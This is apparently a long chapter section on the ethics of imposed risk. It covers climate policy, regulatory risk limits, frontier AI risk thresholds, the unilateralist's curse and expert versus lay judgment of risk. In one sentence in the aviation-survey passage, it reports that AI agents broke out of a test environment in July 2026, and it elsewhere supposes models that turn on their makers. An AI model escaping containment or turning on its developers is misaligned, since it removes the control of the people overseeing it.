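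Most people would probably swap the drugs. Mogensen discusses a similar case and concludes that respect for risk attitudes requires doing what both people prefer, which a moral theory concerned only with good outcomes can't justify. Cibinel thinks that a theory based on the complaints each person could make avoids Blessenohl's dilemma. But Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, also shows that theories that respect risk attitudes either fail to respect welfare in some important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk.

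The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would combine everyone's attitudes into one collective risk function, with extra weight for the cautious, and apply it to the group's total welfare. For Nora and Luis, the total is 14 or 4 if the nurse keeps the packages and 13.8 or 3.8 if she swaps them. Swapping lowers the total in both cases, so no risk function can favor it. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of a risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. Nora and Luis both asked for the swap, and it would be odd to tell them that the nurse had respected their attitudes by refusing it.

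Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could reasonably reject the risk limits that existing contractualist theories allow, including the ex ante version. Scharding would calculate the population's average risk preference and permit only limits below it. This is more practical than satisfying everyone, and it stops a company that is willing to take large risks from setting limits by its own attitude to risk.

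A limit set at the average risk people would accept protects cautious people less well than others. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for some benefit, while the other 100 would accept only 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 11,000, roughly 90 times as much as the cautious residents would accept. Averages are also sensitive to extremes. If one of the 900 would instead accept a 50% chance, the average would rise to about 1 in 1,700. A median would solve that problem, but the cautious minority would still be subject to the majority's limit.

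There may be no fully satisfactory way to combine people's attitudes to risk. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts from two natural requirements. A society should be more cautious if its members are, and it should prefer one risky prospect to another if every member does. Hayashi proves that, among groups that agree with each other about outcomes without risk, a society can meet both only if its ranking of risky prospects always matches one individual's. An average that matches no individual's attitude therefore breaks at least one requirement.

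### Climate policy and people not yet born

Buchak also applies the Risk Principle to people who can't tell us their attitudes to risk. In a simplified example, unlimited carbon emissions lead to a 5% chance of catastrophic warming, while strict limits reduce it to 1%. A catastrophe is worth −10,000 to each future person and −1,000 to each person alive today. If there is no catastrophe, everyone gets 500 with unlimited emissions and 0 with limits. The table gives the value of each policy per person, using *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2.5</sup> for the cautious attitude.

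| Policy | Present people, risk-neutral | Future people, risk-neutral | Future people, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 425 | −25 | −764 |
| Strict limits | −10 | −100 | −248 |

Risk-neutral people in both generations prefer unlimited emissions, but cautious future people prefer limits. Buchak argues that since we don't know future people's attitudes, we should presume they are cautious. Limits are then better for each future person by 516 and worse for each present person by 435. There are at least as many future people as present ones, so if we simply add up these differences, we should choose limits.

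This resembles the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. In its weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. In its strong version, we should take precautions against serious environmental harm if we can't rule it out. Critics such as Cass Sunstein object that the principle is vague and leaves out the costs and dangers of the precautions.

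Buchak's approach takes those costs into account. In the example, a future without catastrophe is worth 500 with unlimited emissions. If it were worth more than about 1,090, even the cautious future people would prefer to take the risk. Risk-neutral people would prefer to take it above about 420. The strong precautionary principle sets no such threshold, and neither does maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Maximin doesn't even favor limits here, because the worst outcome for a future person is −10,000 under either policy.

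The approach is still less precise than its formula suggests, because the answer depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. With *p*² instead of *p*<sup>2.5</sup>, cautious future people would accept unlimited emissions above about 860. Buchak leaves for further study exactly where that limit on caution lies and what to do when people disagree about the probabilities.

Pettigrew has taken the presumption of caution much further. He argues that because humanity's future could go wonderfully or terribly, someone who wants to maximize total welfare and gives enough weight to the terrible outcomes should prefer voluntary human extinction. He offers this conclusion as a reason to distrust setting priorities by following such theories whatever they imply, not as advice.

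Mogensen thinks both arguments misapply the idea of respecting people's attitudes to risk. As the case of Nora and Luis suggests, respect requires looking at each person's own prospects before combining them. We can calculate someone's REU only if we know how well off they would be in every possible outcome. But policies with long-run effects also change who is born, and a person who doesn't exist in some outcome has no level of welfare there, so we can't calculate their REU.

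One could set the welfare of people who don't exist at zero, but Mogensen finds that no more plausible than assigning logic a temperature. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future. The remaining option is to calculate each person's REU on the assumption that they exist, then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about who will. This can go badly wrong. In one of Mogensen's examples, adding a person with a life worth living lowers an option's value from 6.67 to 4.56, even though nothing changes for anyone else.

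This objection shows that we can't defend caution simply by appealing to what each future person would want, but not that we may gamble with the climate. Buchak mentions another possibility, that groups should always use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, whatever their members' own attitudes are. Defenders of this common standard would have to justify that much caution directly and explain why people alive today should pay for it.

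## How much imposed risk is acceptable, from nuclear plants to frontier AI

A rule that requires everyone to be equally cautious still needs a number for how much danger is too much. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr looked for that number in the risks society already lived with. He estimated how many deaths various activities caused per hour of exposure and compared this with their benefits in dollars. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, by what the average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, by how much they added to the average person's income.

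Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

Part of the thousandfold gap comes from measuring risk per hour of exposure. A skier might spend 50 hours a year on the slopes, while a family living beside a power station is exposed to its risks for all 8,760 hours of the year. If skiing is a thousand times as dangerous per hour, it is only about six times as dangerous per year.

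Starr's method also assumes that people accept the risks they live with. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally thought the current risks were too high and saw little relation between those risks and the benefits, though the levels they called acceptable did rise with the benefits. Their answers show that people can live with a risk without accepting it, but a survey of 76 members of one group can't set a limit for a country.

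### Limits for workers and for the public

Regulators also allow more danger for people who have some choice about it, though the difference is much smaller than Starr's.

| Limit | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive, highest tolerable chance of death per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| International Commission on Radiological Protection, yearly dose | 20 millisieverts, averaged over five years | 1 millisievert |
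| US space launches, chance of death or serious injury per launch | 1 in 100,000, for staff of neighboring launch operations | 1 in 1 million |

The ratios are 10, 20 and 10. The radiation commission assumes roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so its limits correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 20,000 for the public, close to the British figures. Workers get pay and training in return for the danger, but many can't easily quit, which may be why regulators don't treat their risk as voluntary, like a skier's. Patients have no dose limit because the radiation is meant to benefit them.

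If a British plant's risk is below the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 but above 1 in a million, its operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Suppose a new valve would cost $1 million and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. The Hand formula wouldn't require the valve, but ALARP might, because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that critics find ALARP vague and think it stifles innovation.

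Many regulators treat a 1 in a million yearly chance of death as the acceptable level for an individual. Koessler and colleagues found that most of them seem to have copied the figure from other industries or countries. A few looked at the risks people take in ordinary life, as Starr did. Maritime regulators, unusually, weighed costs and benefits systematically. They used airlines' revenues to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships.

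In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed standards for acceptable risk and concluded that no fixed level was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, agrees, since nobody would want to run their own life by a single number. He compares two people who live beside the same plant. One is a middle-aged employee who chose the house because it was cheap and close to work. The other is a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived. A limit of one in a million applies equally to both, though only the employee gets anything in return for the risk.

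Fischhoff would instead call a technology acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This resembles Hansson's criterion, and it protects the child from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit. But regulators can't interview everyone about every technology, so Fischhoff would have them find out what trade-offs most people would accept. For a person with unusual fears or needs, the risks might still outweigh the benefits. The proposal also relies on estimates of benefit, which companies can inflate. A fixed maximum risk is cruder, but it protects the child even if someone has exaggerated the plant's benefits to the neighborhood.

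### Why regulators count both people and deaths

Individual risk is one exposed person's chance of death from a source. Collective risk is the expected number of casualties, or the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. US space launch rules limit both. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury from a launch, and the expected number of such casualties among the public may not exceed 0.0001 per launch.

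Suppose a rocket would fly over a city of ten million people and expose each to a risk of exactly 1 in a million. The launch meets the individual limit, yet it would kill or badly injure ten people on average. Suppose another rocket would endanger only one farmer, whose risk is 1 in 10,000. That launch meets the collective limit, but the farmer's risk is 100 times what the individual limit allows.

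Regulators agree much less about collective risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a British rule on transporting dangerous substances that treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. A Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations sets the yearly limit for such an accident at 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter.

The two measures differ most for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance per year of causing one, each person's risk would be at the level many regulators accept. But the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, the figure Häggström calculates for a single release with the same probability. If the British limit for 1,000 deaths became stricter in proportion to the number killed, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than once in 80 billion years. No regulator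 intended that extrapolation, and nobody could verify that a technology met such a limit. However, a regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the end of humanity as no worse than eight billion unrelated accidents spread over many centuries.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as guiding someone without expertise through making a biological weapon, that triggers further safeguards if a model has it. A risk threshold is a level of probability and harm above which the developer may not go ahead.

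Koessler and colleagues explain how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold with a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's ability to a harm. Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an AI model enables a biological attack. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would try, and that the model would give each an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the expected number of attacks the model enables is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, 200 times the risk threshold. Safeguards that stop 99% of the groups would reduce this to 0.0002, still twice the threshold, so the developer needs safeguards that stop 99.5%. Only a model that gave each group less than a 1 in 200,000 additional chance would need no safeguards.

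A developer can test how much a model helps a novice, but not how many groups would try to use it to cause harm. If there were 200 such groups instead of 20, the model would be ten times as dangerous with the same test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes capability thresholds for mainly showing that a harm is possible and often leaving out external factors that affect how likely it is.

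The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are defined in terms of what society cares about. They also let a developer treat different dangers consistently, whereas other kinds of thresholds for hacking and biology may look equally strict but permit very different amounts of expected harm. And a company that has published a maximum risk can't decide, after building a valuable model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

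It can still skew the estimate, and a strict limit gives it a reason to. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can steer the final figure. They consider the estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

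Two years later, developers have mostly taken only the last of these steps. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting definitions as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 8% on how well it defined its risk tolerance, because its framework never explicitly stated one.

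Whoever sets a capability threshold accepts whatever risk comes from models just below it. Capability thresholds can still seem more objective than risk thresholds because outsiders can repeat the capability tests. If the developer never states the risk it has accepted, the people exposed to that risk can't dispute whether it is too high.

### Risks that add up

A risk limit also has to specify what it covers and for how long. Aviation risk is measured per flight-hour and nuclear risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that a biological weapon could take several years to develop and so fall outside that period. It also matters whether hazards are limited separately or together. US launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit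 of 100 in a million for all three. The total barely changed, but under separate limits every new category of hazard would bring a new allowance.

Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would accept from AI development, has the same weakness if people misapply it to individual releases. He chose 2% because he thinks AI might help humanity survive the many other threats to its existence. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for releasing GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new Claude and Gemini. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. With 35 independent releases, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 51%.

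Aaronson's 2% was for continued AI development as a whole, so this objection applies only to someone who applies it to each model separately. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 equally dangerous releases, each release could have a risk of at most 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700.

The 51% figure also depends on the risks of the 35 releases being independent. Suppose instead that the 2% represents doubt about a single fact, such as whether a training method that every company uses makes models turn on their makers. Then either all 35 releases are safe or the first one is fatal, and the total risk stays at 2%. The real case is probably between these two, because models share methods but also differ. Models also become more capable over time, so a good safety record with weaker ones is limited evidence that later ones will be safe.

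Even as a total risk, 2% is high by the standards of other industries. Spread over 50 years, it is a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500 for every person alive, which is four times the highest risk from an industrial plant that British regulators tolerate for a member of the public. Aaronson's personal limit doesn't show that the benefits are worth the risk to everyone else, though he may be right that they are worth it to him.

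### As safe as a passenger plane?

Surveys are one way to find out what risks people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom "expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation". Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so "expect" here must mean "demand" rather than "predict".

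How much safety people demand evidently depends on what they would have to give up. The question about aviation-level safety included no trade-off, and most people will ask for a very safe product if safety seems to require no sacrifice. Other questions did include trade-offs. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both wanted aviation-level safety and would take a risk 300,000 times that of a flight, which has a 1 in 30 million chance of death.

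Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, or 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. Both figures come out approximately right if we use the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI and for AI killing over 10% of humanity. Counting the lesser catastrophe as 800 million deaths, the superforecasters' expected toll by 2100 is

0.0038 × 8 billion + (0.021 − 0.0038) × 800 million ≈ 44 million.

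Spread over 75 years, this is about 590,000 deaths a year, about 3,900 times the roughly 150 people who die annually on commercial flights. With the AI experts' median estimates, the ratio is about 28,000.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but it compares total deaths, whereas an aviation safety standard limits the risk of each flight. By total deaths, road traffic kills around 1.2 million people a year and is about 8,000 times riskier than aviation. AI would then be about half as dangerous as road traffic, a risk that few people would close the roads to avoid. The calculation also converts one possible disaster into a steady yearly toll, which hides the main reason for treating AI differently from cars.

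The survey is more convincing as evidence that people want someone to demonstrate safety in advance. About nine in ten of the Australians surveyed said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, so the respondents answered well before AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

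### How much risk growth could justify

People who will never use AI might still gain a lot from it, for example if a drug discovered with AI cures them. A family under a flight path, by contrast, gets little from the planes overhead. On Hansson's criterion and the ex ante contractualist test, benefits to the people exposed to a risk can justify imposing it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk from AI is worth taking. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance per year of causing human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters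 less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon a year of life becomes worth 10 years of consumption depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value and, in this model, also determines how averse people are to risk. If γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches 10 when *c* = e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55, after 40 years of growth. The tolerable risk is the chance of extinction by then, 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about a third. If γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, after four and a half years, when the chance of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the tolerable risk is 2%.

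All these answers become zero if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, because the loss from another year of AI would then be 12%, while the gain would still be only 10%. Jones acknowledges that both rates are made up. With γ = 1, doubling a made-up rate changes the recommendation from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to stopping immediately, so a regulator can't use the model to set a limit, though it does show which assumptions people need to argue about.

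Later work mostly lowers the model's estimate of acceptable risk. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) accounts for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking large risks to develop it. If growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, for example, AI adds only eight percentage points. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity might give up transformative AI if the extinction risk couldn't be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if there is no limit to how much more consumption can improve a life. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

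Jones finds that people could reasonably accept large existential risks if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes. Longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because extra wealth soon stops adding much to a life, while extra years are the same kind of good that extinction takes away.

These models have a single planner, who chooses for people with the same preferences. Jones notes that people in poor countries would gain more from higher consumption, so they would rationally accept more risk than people who already live well. A "tolerable" risk calculated for the average American may therefore be too low for a farmer in Malawi and too high for a retired dentist in Zurich, though both would be exposed to the same AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who want to prolong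 their own lives should be willing to accept a higher one. This is an argument against letting developers use their own preferences to decide how much risk is acceptable, since they may hope that AI will save them personally.

### What waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligent AI, now emphasizes the danger of not building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die in surgery but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

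In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about another 1,400 years instead. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk is one in three.

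The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a quarter each year, and that 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 80% if it happens now and peaks at 85% if it happens in three years. The actual death rate is lower, at 170,000 deaths a day or about 0.8% of humanity per year, and at that rate the best delay would be seven years. In most of Bostrom's own cases, the best delay is short, and often the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

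Greater caution alone doesn't reverse the simple model's conclusion. A person with Buchak's risk function *p*² would accept a risk of up to 83%, treating the 40 years as certain. The value placed on very long lives matters more. If years beyond the next 100 had no value, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would accept a risk of up to 40%, while an 86-year-old with six years left would accept up to 94%. Bostrom's more complicated models include diminishing value of this kind, but a single launch date still has to suit both people.

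The model also counts only people who already exist. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. At the current death rate, a year's delay would mean at most about 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If only people alive today count, and all deaths are equally bad, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If future people count equally, a reduction of about six in a billion is enough. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the calculation as a case for acceleration. A defender of the paper replied that its stance might be only one component of a more plausible view.

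Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery analogy leaves out what makes the risk imposed. A heart patient consents and risks only their own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including healthy children and people who had refused. On most accounts of rights, being killed by AI is also a different wrong from dying of a disease that AI might have cured.

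Even with this distinction, delay still harms people. A government that banned a safe cure would owe its dying citizens an explanation, and they could fairly call the ban an imposition too. Waiting often does the most harm to the old and the sick, whose claims are urgent by any standard. But their claims are much weaker while the cure is hypothetical and the same technology could kill their grandchildren. They are also mainly claims to medical progress, some of which may not require building the most dangerous systems.

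### Counting only the extra risk

An AI developer may argue that the danger will exist whatever it does, because its rivals are releasing similar models. On this view, the developer should be held responsible only for its marginal risk, the amount its own model adds to the total risk.

For some harms, marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, is clearly the right measure. Criminals hacked computers before AI, so it would be unfair to attribute all hacking to the next chatbot. If a model only repeats what is in a library, withholding the model protects almost nobody. Koessler and colleagues favor marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that developers state the increase in absolute terms. This matters because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. An AI that escapes human control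 is a new danger, so the whole risk counts.

Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models as baselines. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year, and regulators allow each release to add up to 0.1 percentage points to whatever the risk is at the time. After 20 releases, the risk could be 3% a year even if every developer obeyed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

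European transport regulators have a similar-looking rule, GAMAB (from its French initials), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. This works well for railways because existing trains are already fairly safe, and each improvement raises the standard for the next system. An AI developer that compares itself with a reckless rival gets a lower standard. Judge Hand held tug owners liable for lacking radios even though other tugs lacked them too, and by the same reasoning a rival's recklessness does not excuse an AI developer.

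Marginal risk can be zero for every developer even when their models together create a danger. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and any terrorist could use either one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, but withdrawing both would remove the danger. American courts have faced this problem when two carelessly started fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have generally held the person who started each fire liable.

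Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may also take into account the models they expect their rivals to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. A company might sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believe that its release makes the world safer because a worse competitor would otherwise lead. But the competitor can make the same argument, and both have a commercial reason to believe it.

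A limit on the total risk from all developers would avoid these problems. Marginal risk would still be useful for deciding which release adds the least danger for the most benefit. If the limit were 2%, the companies together could take about 35 risks of 1 in 1,700, or fewer, larger ones. Somebody would have to divide up this allowance. No developer could do it alone, because each would need to know the others' plans and would gain by claiming a larger share.

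## Who should judge: the imposer, experts or the people exposed

Even if a limit on total risk is the same for everyone, someone has to estimate how much danger a new dam or chemical would add, and stop the project if it adds too much. A strict limit does little to protect people living below a dam if only the dam's owner checks whether the dam meets it.

### What the builder knows

The people who build a dam usually know it best. They tested the concrete and will probably be the first to notice a crack, while an outside judge might need months to learn what they already know.

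Waiting for permission can also lead to deaths. Suppose a town could install a new water filter that would save 50 lives a year, but a safety review would take two years. If the filter works, 100 people die because of the delay. If it would instead fatally poison 1,000 people, the review saves them. The review saves lives on average only if the chance of poisoning is above 1 in 11. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" (1979) that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a society that demands proof of safety before every trial loses knowledge that would have made it safer.

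But the builder's knowledge may not reach the person who decides. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, including *Challenger*. Feynman suspected that the managers wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the program.

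Even when nobody is biased, the person who imposes a risk may be the one who most underestimates it. In the mid-19th century, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if most landowners judged the danger correctly, one landowner who underestimated it was enough for the rabbits to be released.

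### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as an example. The curse arises when several agents can each do something that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would be good. The more agents there are, the more likely one of them is to badly overestimate the benefits.

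Suppose the true value of an act is −1, so nobody should do it. Each agent's estimate is −1 plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent acts if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than 1 and has a probability of about 16%. With five agents whose errors are independent, the chance that all hold back is 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 58%.

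| Who decides | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One agent | 16% |
| Any one of five agents | 58% |
| Any one of 20 agents | 97% |
| A majority of five agents | 3% |
| Five agents who use their average estimate | 1% |

The agents in this model all want to do good, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If self-interest adds 0.5 to every estimate, the problem gets worse, and a single agent acts 31% of the time, while at least one of five acts 84% of the time.

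The model depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all five agents trust the same flawed study, they all make the same mistake. Five agents are then no more dangerous than one, but a majority vote no longer helps either.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If an act's true value is +1 and any of five people can veto it, somebody blocks it 58% of the time. So giving every exposed person a veto would stop many good projects, even if nobody used the veto selfishly.

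Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could share their evidence, follow existing laws or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead. In one example, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, the best rule for four agents is that each acts only if its estimate is above 1. An act worth −1 then goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

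*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a fully rational agent would become more cautious without a special principle. A scientist's decision to publish a dangerous paper matters only if nobody else publishes it, and if nobody else does, the others probably think it is a bad idea. Suppose 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper is harmful, and it is equally likely to be harmful or useful. If each follows their own judgment, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. If they consider what the others' silence means, a scientist who judges the paper useful should publish it with a probability of only about 15%, and a harmful paper gets published 43% of the time. If they decide together by majority vote, they get it wrong less than 2% of the time.

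A different objection is that people who defied the majority have often done great good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that another norm of deference would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history, though they suspect we remember the successes better than the failures.

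The examples are weak support for letting people rely on their own judgment when they impose risks on others. Slaveholders weren't trying to serve the common good, so the model doesn't apply to Tubman's dispute with them. Washing hands put no patient in danger. The objection is stronger against a duty to conform in what people think or publish than against a rule requiring someone else's agreement before they do something dangerous and irreversible.

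A vote among those able to act may also be unfair. If only three countries could cool the planet with chemicals, two might favor doing it while almost everyone else on Earth objects. Some of the other countries may lack the technology only because they thought using it was a bad idea, so the vote would leave out many of the skeptics.

### The case for experts

Cass Sunstein, who also defends cost-benefit analysis, would rely mainly on experts. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), written by one of his critics, Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to move as much regulatory power as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics.

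His strongest evidence concerns probability. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 if it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 if the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. Fear of the shock seems to have made people largely ignore its probability. Voters who think about cancer this way will demand nearly as much protection from a tiny risk as from a large one.

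People also judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Sunstein argues that democratic governments should respond to "people's values, not to their blunders". Residents' misreading of the evidence is not a good reason for a town to close a safe factory, and closing it would also hurt people.

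### What lay people count as risk

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who ran the 1978 survey on acceptable risk, thinks this view leaves out much of what the public is judging. He and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk of death. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members 22nd.

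The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed per year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League members. To check whether lay people had misjudged the number of deaths, the researchers also asked them to estimate the deaths in an average year. The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 activities, even though they ranked it as the greatest risk.

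In related studies, people rated hazards on scales such as how voluntary the exposure was, how well science understood the danger and how many people an accident could kill at once. Many of these ratings were correlated, and Slovic called one correlated group "dread". It combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Lay people judged hazards that scored high on dread to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Experts' judgments of risk were only weakly related to dread.

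Philosophers also give control and fairness as reasons for treating imposed risks differently, so a regulator who dismisses these concerns as ignorance is making a moral judgment. But the studies don't show that the public's ratings reflect only values. Thinking that a disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths is a value judgment, while thinking that reactors are likely to cause such disasters is a factual claim that engineers may be able to correct. The experts may also have taken "risk" to mean expected deaths, while everyone else took it to mean something closer to "reason to worry". If so, the two groups disagreed less than their rankings suggest.

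Experts bring values and interests to their judgments too. When Slovic and two colleagues surveyed toxicologists in the early 1990s, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities did. The survey can't show whether employers influenced their toxicologists or whether less worried toxicologists chose industry. Either way, the answer an agency got would depend on which group it picked its experts from.

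The people exposed may also know things that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium onto the hills of northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep there. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had relied on knowledge of clay soils, which hold cesium so that plants absorb little of it, but grass in the hills' acid, peaty soil kept taking it up. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that scientists had ignored what the farmers knew about the local land and how sheep graze on it.

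### Values or blunders?

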